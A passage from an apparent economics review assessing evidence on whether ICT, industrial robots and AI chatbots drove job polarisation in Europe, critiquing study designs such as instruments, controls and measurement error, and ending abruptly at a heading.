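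Firms that responded to the incentive reduced their demand for workers who analyse data, but not for other types of worker. In the earlier tax experiment, by contrast, professionals gained. Most of the industry studies measure the ICT capital that firms own. By that measure, the firms that responded to the incentive adopted more ICT, although they were slower to take up technologies that many people would call more advanced. Studies of recent years therefore also need to count rented computing, as Reljic and colleagues tried to do with their measure of digital inputs.

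### Gains at the top, but not at the bottom

The Norwegian and British experiments support the industry studies' finding that ICT raises demand for high-paid work. They also help interpret the manufacturing result of Breemersch and colleagues, because the ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers can rise through hiring at the top or job losses in the middle. In Britain, the firms that bought more ICT increased the pay and hours of their professional staff, with no clear change for craft workers and operators. In the short run, much of the rise in the ratio may therefore come from growth at the top rather than losses in the middle.

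Evidence that ICT harmed workers in the middle is weaker and less consistent. In Britain, the losses fell on sales and office staff, whose earnings fell by about a fifth as much as earnings at the top rose. In Finland, process and production workers were more likely to lose their jobs at firms that used a lot of ICT. Gaggl and Wright suggest that firms need skilled people as soon as new systems arrive but can delay replacing the workers whose tasks those systems take over. They cite American research which found that about 92 per cent of the routine jobs lost since the 1980s disappeared within a year of a recession. A study of four years without a deep recession could easily miss most of that loss.

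Neither experiment found that ICT increased low-paid work. The British design was unlikely to detect an increase, because it compares firms of nearly the same size and would miss jobs that appear elsewhere, such as in new restaurants. The Norwegian design is better suited to finding such jobs because it covers all working-age residents of a municipality. The employment rate of people without a high school diploma did not rise, though it should have if better-paid graduates had spent their extra money on meals and cleaning nearby.

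This test of the spending effect is inconclusive, because a 2 per cent pay rise for graduates adds little to restaurant spending, and many people with a high school diploma also work in restaurants. But there is still no demonstrated link between ICT and the growth of low-paid service jobs in France and Finland, even in firm-level data.

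## Whether the changes can be attributed to ICT

The broadband and tax experiments show that ICT raised demand for high-paid work in Norway and Britain in the early 2000s. It doesn't follow that ICT caused the changes across European industries, where no outside event determined who bought computers. Breemersch and colleagues describe the link between ICT and high-paid polarisation in manufacturing as "more causal in nature" because it remained under their stricter controls, but those controls don't rule out several other explanations.

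### Trends that an industry shares across countries

Suppose chemical firms everywhere move from bulk products such as fertiliser to specialised ones such as medicines, and therefore need more scientists, whatever computers they use. Textile firms make no such change. The table gives hypothetical changes over a decade in two countries.

| Country and industry | ICT per hour (%) | High-paid per middle-paid worker (%) |
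|---|---|---|
| Country A, chemicals | +100 | +20 |
| Country A, textiles | +40 | +5 |
| Country B, chemicals | +60 | +20 |
| Country B, textiles | +40 | +5 |

In both countries, chemical firms added more ICT than textile firms and shifted further towards high-paid staff. A regression that compares industries within each country therefore gives a positive estimate, in which 1 per cent more ICT is associated with a 0.3 per cent higher ratio of high-paid staff. But chemical firms in country A added far more ICT than those in country B, and the mix of staff changed by the same amount in both. If the regression also removes each industry's average change, the estimate falls to zero.

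Breemersch and colleagues don't control for what happened in each industry each year, so their estimate doesn't separate the effect of ICT from, for example, a change that affected the chemical industry throughout Europe. Jerbashian's regressions also lack this control. When Michaels and colleagues added industry controls, their results lost statistical significance.

The best reply is that industry controls may remove the effect of ICT along with the rival trend. Computers got cheaper worldwide, so any effect on staffing should appear in the same industries everywhere. Suppose that ICT in chemicals grew by 80 per cent in both countries, and that the gap between the measured 100 and 60 per cent is a statistical error. The estimate with industry controls would then be zero even if ICT had caused the entire shift towards scientists. The loss of statistical significance is therefore compatible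 with either a large effect of ICT or no effect.

Researchers can attribute changes to ICT more reliably if they control for specific rival explanations. Michaels and colleagues controlled for research spending in 1980, which should capture much of the explanation based on specialised chemicals, and the ICT estimate in traded industries fell by only about a fifth. But this control would not capture the deregulation of banking in many rich countries in the 1980s, which gave banks reasons unrelated to ICT to hire analysts.

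### Whether the hiring came first

Suppose a firm employs 30 engineers with €2,000 of ICT each and 70 machine operators with €500 each, an average of €950 per worker. It wins an order for a new product and hires ten more engineers, equipped like the others. Its ICT per worker rises by 10 per cent, to about €1,045, and its number of engineers per operator rises by a third. A regression would link the two changes, although the order caused both and ICT replaced no workers. Breemersch and colleagues compare ICT and staffing in the same year, so they cannot tell from the timing which changed first.

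*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) is the best-known warning against treating such correlations as causal. It uses surveys of German workers from 1979 to 1991/92. People who used computers at work earned more than people who didn't, by about a third in the last survey. But people who used pencils or other office tools also earned more. Pencil users earned more because of the kind of people they were and the jobs they had, not because they used pencils, and the same could be true of computer users.

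Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the exercise with the 1998/99 survey. The table shows the pay gap between users and non-users of each tool as she added controls one set at a time. The gaps are in logarithms, so 0.10 means roughly 10 per cent. Standard errors are in brackets where she reports them.

| Controls | Computer | Pencil |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.275 | 0.057 |
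| Education, experience and other personal characteristics | 0.182 (0.005) | 0.033 (0.010) |
| Tasks at work as well | 0.123 (0.006) | 0.016 (0.011) |
| Employer and region as well | 0.122 (0.008) | 0.016 (0.013) |
| Occupation as well | 0.076 (0.010) | 0.005 (0.013) |

The pencil gap disappears among people with similar backgrounds and tasks, while a computer gap of about 8 per cent remains after all controls. Even so, differences between the people and jobs involved accounted for more than 70 per cent of the original computer gap.

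The disappearance of the pencil gap is weaker evidence for an effect of computers than it looks. Spitz-Oener found that in 1979 computers and pencils were both typical of office workers, technicians and sales clerks. By 1998/99, computers still were, but 92 per cent of the workers surveyed used pencils, which had become more typical of mechanics, masons and nurses. The gap may have disappeared because pencils stopped being a sign of office work while computers remained one. Spitz-Oener offers a different explanation, which she calls speculative. Occupations where computer use grew faster also shifted further towards analysis and dealing with people, whereas growth in pencil use showed no such pattern.

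She also found signs that employers gave computers to the workers who would benefit most from them. Before controlling for occupation, she estimated a gain of about 14 per cent for the people who had computers, compared with 12 per cent for an average worker. This selection is a reason to distrust simple comparisons of users and non-users.

A more basic reply to the pencil finding, which Spitz-Oener credits to the economist Kevin Lang, is that ICT can change demand for a whole group of workers without creating a pay gap between users and non-users within it. A hospital's new records system might raise demand for doctors and reduce demand for filing clerks, even if doctors who use the system earn no more than doctors who don't. The pencil finding is therefore evidence against relying on individual pay gaps, but much weaker evidence against the task argument.

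Reverse causation can't fully explain the results either, because ICT became available or cheaper in Norway and Britain for reasons unrelated to any firm's hiring, and professionals still gained. But causation can run both ways at once, and the industry regressions can't separate the two directions.

### Errors in the ICT data

Random errors in the ICT data usually make its effect look smaller than it is. Some industries will appear to have bought many computers when they didn't, and their staffing won't have changed, which weakens the association. In the simplest case:

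estimate = true effect × V ÷ (V + E)

V is the variance of real ICT growth across industries, and E is the variance of the errors.

Michaels and colleagues use measurement error to explain why their estimates roughly halved over twelve-year periods. In the regression for graduates with all controls, the estimate was 0.18 (standard error 0.10) over twelve years and 0.47 from 1980 to 2004. If each industry's ICT grows at a steady pace, doubling the period doubles the real differences between industries and quadruples their variance, V. The error variance, E, stays the same because it comes only from errors in the first and last years. For the estimate to halve over the shorter period, E must be twice the twelve-year V. The shorter period then yields a third of the true effect and the longer one two-thirds, which would put the true effect for graduates at about 0.70 rather than 0.47.

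That calculation attributes the entire difference to random error, but there are other possible explanations. Firms may need a decade to reorganise around new systems. Slow industry trends unrelated to ICT would also affect long-run estimates more, because short-lived swings in ICT spending average out over long periods. A larger long-run estimate is therefore not necessarily more accurate.

Strict controls make random error more damaging, because they remove real differences in ICT and leave the errors. This may partly explain why Breemersch and colleagues' manufacturing estimate nearly halved under stricter controls and their services estimate disappeared.

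Other errors can exaggerate the role of ICT. If industries that moved work abroad also bought computers, the estimated effect of ICT in Breemersch and colleagues' regressions will include part of the effect of offshoring, which they measured less well. An undercount of clerks could be worse if it affected both the employment and the hours data. It would raise both ICT per hour and the ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers, creating a false association between them.

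### What the instruments must satisfy

An instrumental variable can deal with both reverse causation and random error if its assumptions hold. Michaels and colleagues use two such variables. Jerbashian uses falling IT prices in a similar way, but without a formal instrument.

| Source of differences in ICT | Why it should work | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| American ICT intensity in 1980 | Industries suited to computers bought more as prices fell | These industries had no other reason to hire more graduates |
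| Routine work in American industries at the start | Cheap computers are most useful where there is a lot of routine work | Routine work did not affect later staffing through offshoring or trade |
| Falling IT prices | They matter most to industries that depend on IT | Nothing else changed those industries during the same years |

Michaels and colleagues used American ICT intensity as the instrument and got very similar results when they left the United States out of the sample, so American staffing decisions didn't produce the finding. But an industry's American intensity is the same for every European country in the regression, so industry controls would absorb all the variation in the instrument. The instrument therefore can't separate the effect of ICT from trends that an industry shares across countries, such as banking deregulation, which would bias the instrumented estimate too.

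The amount of routine work an industry had initially is closer to the theory but has a more obvious flaw. Routine jobs are often easy to move abroad, so industries that had many of them could have lost middle-paid workers to offshoring even without adopting ICT.

Reverse causation is a small worry for IT prices, since no European bank's hiring could noticeably change the world price of computers. The measure of which industries depend on IT is weaker. Jerbashian averages American IT spending over 1993 to 2007, the same years in which European staffing changed. If a worldwide boom in finance made American banks buy IT and European banks hire professionals, it would affect both the IT measure and the staffing changes that the measure is meant to explain. A measure from before 1993 would have been safer.

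Both instruments that Michaels and colleagues use are also rather weak predictors of ICT growth. Economists measure an instrument's strength with an F-statistic, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 10 is too weak to trust. The F-statistic is 10.5 for American ICT intensity and 6.5 for routine work. In traded industries it is about 6. The instrumented estimates for those industries imply that ICT and research together explain over half of the growth in graduates' share of pay, but Michaels and colleagues warn that this figure is unreliable.

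If an instrument only weakly predicts ICT growth, even a small flaw in it can cause a large error in the estimated effect. Suppose that each extra point of American ICT intensity in 1980 predicts 0.5 points more ICT growth in Europe, but is also associated with a 0.2-point rise in graduates' pay share for an unrelated reason. The method would attribute those 0.2 points to ICT, which would add 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 to its estimated effect. If the instrument predicted only 0.2 points more ICT growth, the error would be 1.0. The larger effects that Michaels and colleagues found with instruments could therefore come from correcting random error, as they suggest, or from magnifying a modest bias.

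### Trade and technology as causes of each other

Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015) found in *Trade Induced Technical Change?* that Chinese competition made European firms adopt more technology, although studies that compare ICT with Chinese imports usually treat them as rival explanations. They followed firms in twelve countries between 1996 and 2007, measuring IT by computers per worker at each site. In their most recent five-year comparison, a rise of 10 percentage points in China's share of an industry's imports was associated with about 3 per cent more computers per worker. The figure was 1.7 per cent and still statistically significant when they allowed each narrow industry its own trend, a stricter test than most associations between ICT and jobs have faced.

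To establish causation, Bloom and colleagues used the removal of textile quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization, the same event that Keller and Utar used in Denmark. The quotas resulted from bargaining decades earlier and varied almost haphazardly across products. They covered 77 per cent of cotton fabric products but only 2 per cent of wool fabrics, and all women's dresses but only 5 per cent of men's trousers. When the quotas ended, Chinese imports of the affected products rose by an average of 240 per cent. The method assumes that industries with tight quotas in 2000 were not about to change their technology anyway. Bloom and colleagues found no sign that these industries had already been following a different trend.

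*On "Trade Induced Technical Change"* (Campbell and Mau, 2020) casts doubt on Bloom and colleagues' finding that Chinese imports led firms to file more patents. Bloom and colleagues had added one to every firm's patent count before taking logarithms, because many firms had no patents in a given year and zero has no logarithm. In the textile data, average patents per firm fell by 94 per cent between 2000 and 2005 both in industries exposed to China and in the others, largely because recent applications were still pending. But the exposed firms had fewer patents to begin with, so adding one makes their decline look like 39 per cent and that of the other firms like 63 per cent. This makes it look as if exposure to China helped. When Campbell and Mau corrected coding errors in a check that should have avoided this problem, the positive effect disappeared.

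*A reply to Campbell and Mau* (Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen, 2021) answers that the criticism concerns one of nine results. The important result for polarisation is the one for computers per worker, which does not depend on how patents are counted.

Bloom and colleagues attribute almost 15 per cent of the rise in European firms' IT between 2000 and 2007 to Chinese competition. Breemersch and colleagues attribute 33 per cent of high-paid polarisation in manufacturing to ICT and 4 per cent to Chinese imports. If Chinese competition also caused 15 per cent of the ICT growth in their data, about 5 of those 33 points would be due to China, raising its total contribution from 4 per cent to around 9. Bloom and colleagues think their figure could be two to four times larger after allowing for offshoring and for bias in the basic estimates, which would shift 10 to 20 points from ICT to China. The two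 studies measure ICT differently, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows how much the split depends on whether one attributes polarisation to ICT or to whatever led firms to adopt it.

Offshoring can also raise ICT intensity without any investment. Bloom and colleagues found more computers per worker where firms bought more of their inputs from China, presumably because the work that moved abroad used few computers. A company that closes its assembly line and keeps its design office then has more ICT per hour worked and a higher ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers. In an industry regression, this would appear as polarisation associated with ICT.

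ICT can also make offshoring easier, as the British tax break suggested. In the study by Michaels and colleagues, a measure of offshoring was no longer significant once they controlled for ICT and research spending. Offshoring may have had little effect, or it may have had an effect but been caused by technology.

### Too few countries for reliable standard errors

Breemersch and colleagues have 2,053 observations for manufacturing, from fewer than 20 countries. Belgian chemicals in 2003 and Belgian chemicals in 2004 are not independent observations, so the researchers calculated standard errors that allow for any correlation between observations from the same country. This method tends to understate the uncertainty when there are only a few countries.

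The main estimate is only narrowly statistically significant. It is 0.128 with a standard error of 0.054, which gives a t-statistic of 2.4, and with so few countries the threshold for significance is about 2.1. If the true standard error were an eighth larger, the result would no longer be significant. The method also assumes that countries are independent of each other, which is doubtful if Belgian and German chemical firms respond to the same world market.

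Michaels and colleagues found a negative link between ICT and middle-educated workers' share of pay in all eleven of their countries. If there were no link and the countries were independent, the chance of eleven negative estimates would be 1 in 2,048. This consistency is good evidence against a fluke, but it does little to rule out a shared trend. A trend that favoured graduates in banks and telephone companies everywhere would also produce eleven negative estimates.

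### From industries to the whole economy

Even if every estimate were unbiased, comparing industries would not show how many middle-paid jobs the whole economy lost, because changes in one industry affect others. In a hypothetical country, banks adopt new software and cut 100 clerk jobs, while shops do not adopt any.

| What happens in shops | Change in banks | Change in shops | Banks minus shops | Whole economy |
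|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −100 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| They hire 60 of the clerks as office staff | −100 | +60 | −160 | −40 |
| Online banking lets them cut 50 clerks of their own | −100 | −50 | −50 | −150 |

A regression estimates job losses from the difference in employment changes between banks and shops. This difference is four times the true loss if shops hire the displaced clerks, but only a third of it if better banking software also saves work in shops. Whether the regression overstates or understates the loss depends on links between industries that it leaves out.

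Breemersch and colleagues' claim that ICT explains a third of high-paid polarisation in manufacturing assumes that ICT has the same effect when every industry adopts it as when one industry adopts it faster than the others. They controlled for each country in each year, so their elasticity of 0.128 reflects only differences in ICT growth between manufacturing industries in the same country and year. They then multiplied it by all ICT growth, including the growth those industries had in common. If all manufacturers compete for the same engineers, this common growth probably has a smaller effect, because engineers' pay rises and firms hire fewer of them.

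Michaels and colleagues acknowledge that they have no model of the whole economy and call their calculations "back of the envelope". Goos and colleagues model some effects that pass from one industry to another through product prices, but they take relative wages as given.

### Education, women's employment and migration

Each generation of European workers in these decades had more schooling than the last. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues point out that firms choose their production methods partly to suit the available workers. A company may set up an analysis department and buy software for it because its city has many graduates. In that case, education would have caused both the ICT adoption and the high-paid jobs.

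Michaels and colleagues note that graduates' relative pay has risen since the early 1980s in the United States, Britain and many other countries. A growing supply of graduates should, on its own, have lowered it, so demand for graduates must have grown as well. But we can't tell from pay alone whether ICT was the reason.

Wage data are less useful for explaining the decline in middle-paid work. If demand for clerks and machine operators fell, their relative pay should have fallen along with their numbers. Goos and colleagues found no clear relationship between an occupation's pay growth in Europe from 1993 to 2006 and how routine or offshorable it was. They also cite research on Germany in the 1990s, where pay and employment growth were only weakly related across occupations and moved in opposite directions in those below the median wage. They suggest that minimum wages and collective bargaining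 stop pay from adjusting. That is plausible, but it means that European wage data cannot confirm that middle-paid employment shrank because demand fell rather than because the supply of workers changed.

Women filled about two-thirds of the net new jobs in the EU after the late 1990s, according to Torrejón Pérez and colleagues. Many took low-paid care and service work, while the growing number of female graduates moved into well-paid professions. More women at work could therefore raise employment at both ends of the pay scale. But this can't explain the whole shift towards high-paid occupations, because Jerbashian found that shift among men and women separately.

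Migration may well explain the growth in low-paid jobs that ICT does not. During Spain's boom before the financial crisis, migrants took most of the new jobs in the lowest-paid fifths, and the pattern was similar in Ireland. Switzerland attracted more highly skilled migrants, who added to employment at the top. Migrants who take low-paid jobs can also lead native workers to move into better-paid ones.

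Goos and colleagues partly tested these explanations. They calculated how many workers each occupation would have had if women and migrants had grown in number but stayed in their usual occupations, and used the result as an instrument for wages. Routine occupations still shrank faster than others, so women's employment and migration are unlikely to account for the decline of routine work. The test didn't cover education.

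### Wage-setting institutions

*Structural Change, Employment, and Inequality in Europe* (2024) describes research arguing that technology and trade alone don't determine who gains from economic change, because political decisions also shape how wages are set. A high minimum wage may prevent employers from creating low-paid jobs, so a country upgrades where it would otherwise have polarised. Germany loosened its rules on non-standard employment in the late 1990s and early 2000s, which may have added jobs in the lowest-paid fifth. Governments also create jobs, directly or indirectly accounting for 15 to 35 per cent of employment in most EU countries, mostly in services with many well-paid posts. Torrejón Pérez and colleagues cite Sweden, with its strong unions and large public services, as the clearest case of institutions that favour upgrading.

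Direct tests have found little effect of labour-market institutions on polarisation. In the manufacturing regression for high-paid polarisation, Breemersch and colleagues estimate coefficients of 0.331 for union membership (standard error 0.697), 0.008 for employment protection (0.078) and −0.073 for the minimum wage (0.119), all compatible with zero. Goos and colleagues also conclude that changes in wage-setting institutions explain little of Europe's polarisation.

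But the minimum wage measure has a serious flaw. It is the minimum wage divided by the average wage, and Breemersch and colleagues set it to zero for countries without a legal minimum. Sweden and Denmark therefore get a value of zero, even though unions and employers there negotiate wage floors that are high by European standards. The researchers also had no data on pay by occupation, and they accept that institutions may have affected wages even if they didn't affect the mix of jobs.

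Controlling for each country in each year doesn't fully remove these influences either, because national changes that affect industries unevenly can still be mistaken for effects of ICT. A higher minimum wage raises costs in restaurants but hardly affects banks. Spanish builders hired many more migrants than Spanish insurers did, and new graduates went to the industries that had a use for them, which were often the ones buying computers.

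### How the research designs rank

The table ranks the study designs by how strongly they support a causal claim about ICT, with the strongest first. The most credible designs also cover the fewest firms and the shortest periods, so a study near the top is not necessarily better for every purpose.

| Rank | Design | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norwegian broadband and the British tax break | ICT raised demand for graduates or high-paid staff in the places and firms studied | How far it changed occupations' shares of employment |
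| 2 | American ICT intensity as an instrument (Michaels and colleagues) | European hiring decisions and random errors are unlikely to explain the whole link with graduates' pay | Trends that an industry shares across countries, and the size of the effect |
| 3 | Falling IT prices (Jerbashian) | IT-dependent industries moved from middle-paid to high-paid work as IT got cheaper | Anything else that changed those industries in the same years |
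| 4 | ICT and staffing in European industries (Breemersch and colleagues) and Finnish firms (Kerr and colleagues) | Heavier users of ICT had different changes in staffing | Shared trends, and whether ICT or hiring came first |
| 5 | Routine scores multiplied by time (Goos and colleagues) | Routine occupations shrank faster than others | Whether computers were responsible |

The Danish evidence on trade is stronger than the evidence on ICT in one respect, because it combines an outside event (the end of the textile quotas) with data on people's moves between occupations, which none of the ICT designs does. The estimate that ICT explains a third of high-paid polarisation in manufacturing comes from comparing industries over time, so it is the share ICT would explain if the whole association were causal.

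## How robots and artificial intelligence differ from earlier ICT

Most of the evidence linking ICT to European jobs concerns office computers, software and communication equipment from before 2010. Whether this evidence applies to industrial robots and artificial intelligence (AI) depends on which tasks each technology can take over and which workers do them.

An industrial robot follows rules written by a programmer, as conventional software does, but it handles physical objects. Most robot studies use figures from the International Federation of Robotics, which counts only machines that work without an operator and that users can reprogram for different jobs, such as welding, painting or packing, and so excludes conveyor belts.

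Routine tasks are defined as those whose rules a programmer can write down, and earlier ICT could automate only these. AI based on machine learning does not have this limit, because it finds statistical patterns in examples. A program trained on enough handwriting, for instance, can read a scrawled cheque.

| Technology | Work it can take over | Occupations most directly affected | Usual pay band |
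|---|---|---|---|
| Office computers and conventional software | Storing, sorting and calculating by fixed rules | Office clerks, bookkeepers | Mostly middle |
| Industrial robots | Repeated physical work, such as welding and assembly | Machine operators, metalworkers | Middle |
| AI that learns from data | Analysis, drafting, programming, recognising images | Professionals, technicians, clerks | High and middle |

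Robots should therefore affect the same part of the pay scale as earlier ICT, but in factories instead of offices. There is less reason to expect AI to affect that part of the pay scale.

### ICT and robots compared

Albinowski and Lewandowski (2022), in *The Impact of ICT and Robots on Labour Market Outcomes*, estimated the effects of both technologies together in 14 European countries from 2010 to 2018. They used employers' records on 21 million workers in firms with at least ten staff, covering about 22 industries per country. For each industry, they calculated the share of employees in each of eight groups defined by sex and age, and related four-year changes in these shares to growth in ICT capital and robots per worker.

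The study divided both measures of technology adoption by employment in 2010, so an industry could not appear to adopt more technology just by laying people off. It used adoption by the same industry in other European countries as instruments. This reduces the risk that the estimates reflect a country's staffing needs driving its technology purchases, but trends that an industry shares across countries could still bias them.

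The table gives the change in each group's share of an industry's employment, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Group | €1,000 more ICT capital per worker | One more robot per 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Women 20–29 | +0.130 (0.067) | +0.250 (0.085) |
| Women 30–49 | +0.196 (0.106) | +0.095 (0.089) |
| Women 50–59 | −0.004 (0.066) | −0.036 (0.055) |
| Women 60 and over | −0.208 (0.055) | −0.168 (0.075) |
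| Men 20–29 | +0.007 (0.077) | −0.113 (0.077) |
| Men 30–49 | −0.116 (0.119) | −0.310 (0.156) |
| Men 50–59 | −0.105 (0.089) | +0.148 (0.093) |
| Men 60 and over | +0.074 (0.046) | +0.042 (0.041) |

Both ICT and robots reduced the oldest women's share of employment. Younger women gained share, although the ICT estimate for women in their twenties drops to 0.03 when the whole period is treated as one eight-year change. Robots reduced the share of men aged 30 to 49. Neither technology had a clear effect on any group's relative pay.

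The estimates by occupation matter more for polarisation. They use four task groups, which only partly match the usual pay bands.

| Occupations | ICT | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive (managers, most professionals) | +0.551 (0.367) | +0.308 (0.244) |
| Routine cognitive (clerks, sales workers) | −0.261 (0.359) | +0.125 (0.123) |
| Routine manual (machine operators, metalworkers) | −0.153 (0.168) | −0.481 (0.212) |
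| Non-routine manual (carers, cleaners, builders, drivers) | −0.160 (0.138) | +0.094 (0.133) |

The four ICT estimates suggest a shift from clerical to professional work, as in the earlier studies, but all are compatible with no effect. Robots clearly reduced routine manual work. The losses fell on men under 50, while the employment share of men over 60 in these jobs rose slightly, so factories probably hired fewer young men rather than dismissing older ones. The ICT-related losses among older women were concentrated in cognitive occupations, where Albinowski and Lewandowski think a lack of computer skills held them back.

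They conclude that ICT played a much larger role than robots over the period, partly because every industry uses ICT, whereas at least three-quarters of the industries in their data had almost no robots. They estimate that the two technologies together lowered the oldest women's share of employment by 0.41 points by 2018, with ICT accounting for 0.31 points. The ICT estimate may be too high, because the average rise in ICT capital they report, €315 per worker over four years, would imply a loss of about 0.13 points over eight years. Industries may be weighted differently in the two figures.

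The conclusion also concerns workers' age and sex. In the study, only robots have a clear effect on the mix of occupations.

### Robots in German regions

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studies whole local economies, using social security records for 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014.

Nobody had counted the robots in each region, so they predicted the number from national figures:

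predicted exposure = Σ (industry's share of the region's jobs in 1994 × new robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationally)

If car makers employ a tenth of a region's workers and the national car industry adds 100 robots per 1,000 workers, car-making contributes 10 robots per 1,000 workers to the region's exposure. The average region's total exposure, across all industries, was 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers. Robot adoption in seven other European countries provided the instruments for this exposure.

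Each additional robot was associated with about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in the rest of the local economy, leaving total employment roughly unchanged. The estimate for manufacturing employment growth is −0.47 points per unit of exposure, with a conventional standard error of 0.16. But regions with similar industries tend to suffer similar shocks, and allowing for this raises the standard error to 0.29, which makes the estimate compatible with zero. The estimated gain elsewhere (0.72, standard error 0.46) is also compatible with zero.

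Within manufacturing, each robot was associated with 2.3 fewer routine jobs and 0.6 more non-routine jobs, though the estimate for non-routine jobs is very imprecise. Most of the new jobs outside manufacturing were in services to other businesses, such as IT, cleaning and security. These services include some of the best-paid and some of the worst-paid work, so the regional estimates don't show whether robots polarised employment as a whole.

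People who already worked in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their original plant, often moving to a better-paid, less routine job there. Young people bore most of the adjustment because factories created fewer jobs for them. More of them started in services, and more went to university. Robots lowered the earnings of machine operators and raised those of managers and technical scientists, but affected people with and without degrees about equally. This fits routine-biased technological change better than skill-biased change.

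Dauth and colleagues also controlled for each region's ICT investment, as predicted from its industries. A region with €157 more predicted investment per worker, a typical difference, had employment growth nearly 4 points lower over the 20 years. ICT was only a control, and the industries that bought most of it may have shrunk for other reasons. Still, this result is a second sign that robots were not more important than ICT, even in the European country that used robots most intensively.

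### Why AI could change the pattern

Software that searches case law leaves the lawyer to read the cases and write the argument. AI can summarise the cases and draft the argument, which is part of the work clients pay lawyers to do.

The economist Michael Webb compared the text of patents with job descriptions to identify the work each technology was designed to do. According to the European Central Bank's summary of his results, AI is likely to affect high-skilled workers more than software or robots did. Whether AI reduces the number of lawyers, for example, depends on the same conditions that determined whether earlier ICT reduced the number of clerks.

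The table shows how a hypothetical country's employment might change in three cases.

| What happens | Low-paid (%) | Middle-paid (%) | High-paid (%) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 25 | 40 | 35 | – |
| AI replaces clerks and makes professionals more productive | 25 | 36 | 39 | High-paid polarisation continues |
| AI replaces professionals, some of whom take middle-paid jobs | 26 | 43 | 31 | The middle recovers |
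| AI replaces professionals and clerks | 31 | 37 | 32 | Employment shifts to low-paid work |

Pay could also change before employment does. If AI supplies some of the scarce expertise an occupation requires, more people can do the job and employers may pay less for it. The occupation could then grow while its relative pay falls, and a study that ranks occupations by their initial pay would count this as growth in high-paid work.

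### AI before chatbots

Many studies of AI and jobs use exposure scores, which rate how far a technology could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. These scores do not measure whether employers have adopted the technology. For example, a translator at an agency that uses no AI has the same score as one at an agency that has replaced half its staff with AI.

*New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) used two such scores to study 15 euro area countries and the UK from 2011 to 2019. One was Webb's, and the other, by the economist Edward Felten and co-authors, links progress in AI applications such as image recognition to the work that people do. AI in those years could recognise images, recommend products and detect fraud, but generative AI, which produces text and pictures, was not yet widely used.

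The study divided employment into cells, each combining a detailed occupation with one of six broad sectors, and compared each cell's growth with its exposure. The table gives the percentage change in a cell's share of employment associated with moving up 25 percentiles in the exposure ranking.

| Occupations | Webb's score | Felten's score |
|---|---|---|
| All | +2.6 | +4.3 |
| Most skilled third | +3.1 | +6.6 |
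| Middle and least skilled thirds | No significant change | No significant change |

Occupations more exposed to AI grew, and the growth came from skilled work. Exposure to conventional software was not strongly associated with employment in the same years, and neither technology had much association with relative pay. Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues (2025) report the same pattern in the journal version of *New technologies and jobs in Europe* and add that exposed occupations lost share in very few countries.

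Albanesi and colleagues say that their results are not causal estimates. Many of the exposed occupations are high-paid and were growing as a share of employment long before employers could buy this kind of AI, so the association could be positive even if AI had no effect. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that AI was cutting skilled employment before 2020.

### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

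Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured who actually used AI by surveying Danish workers in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces replied to the second survey. They linked the answers from both surveys to official records of pay, hours and occupations up to December 2024. The data therefore cover chatbots from the first two years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, but not the much more capable systems that followed.

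The survey covers 11 occupations that score highly for exposure to chatbots. Nine would usually count as high-paid, including software developers, lawyers, accountants and teachers. The other two, office clerks and customer support staff, are mostly middle-paid. The survey is therefore a direct test of whether AI had begun to affect high-paid work.

By late 2024, about 43 per cent of employers in these occupations encouraged staff to use chatbots. Yet chatbot users' earnings and hours had not changed relative to those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. Users earned 4 to 9 per cent more than non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. The same kind of selection affected the German workers who used computers in the 1980s.

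Total hours also changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at other workplaces, and the estimates again rule out effects above 2 per cent. There was no significant effect on employment in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for individual occupations are much less precise.

The results for young workers show why exposure scores can mislead. Employment of people early in their careers fell in several exposed occupations, as it did in the United States. But the share of young workers fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others, and the estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. A study that had only exposure scores might have attributed the fall in employment to AI.

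Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbots could have reduced the overall share of young workers by at most 0.14 percentage points (0.43 × 0.33). They call this a small fraction of the actual fall, which was about 0.6 percentage points from a starting share of around 8 per cent. The upper bound is nearly a quarter of that fall, so chatbots could have made a modest contribution.

The study could understate the effect for two reasons. First, it mostly compares heavier use with lighter use, because chatbots were also common at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. At those workplaces, 41 per cent of workers had used one for work and 7 per cent did so daily, compared with 76 and 18 per cent where employers encouraged use but provided no chatbot or training. Second, the study could miss a change that affected all employers alike, for instance if firms that had not adopted chatbots also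 stopped hiring juniors because they expected to need fewer of them.

The researchers argue that such spillovers were small, partly because 99.5 per cent of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This is good evidence about people in work, but it can't cover graduates who never got a job in these occupations, because the survey sampled people who already had one.

Work did change in ways that employment counts by occupation don't show. About 17 per cent of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, among teachers, detecting homework written by AI. Most users who saved time spent it on other work. Measures of ICT capital would probably leave out the chatbots too, since many cost employers little or nothing.

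The only clear change in the official records was in people's occupations. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4 per cent of a full-time job relative to non-users, because more of them had recently moved into it. The link between chatbot use and these moves was strongest in IT support, and there was some sign of it among office clerks. Users who changed occupation tended to move into better-paid ones, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers.

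This could mean that chatbots let people do jobs they previously lacked the expertise for. Experiments the researchers cite found the largest productivity gains among less experienced workers. But people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help, so changing jobs may have led them to use chatbots.

### What employers expect

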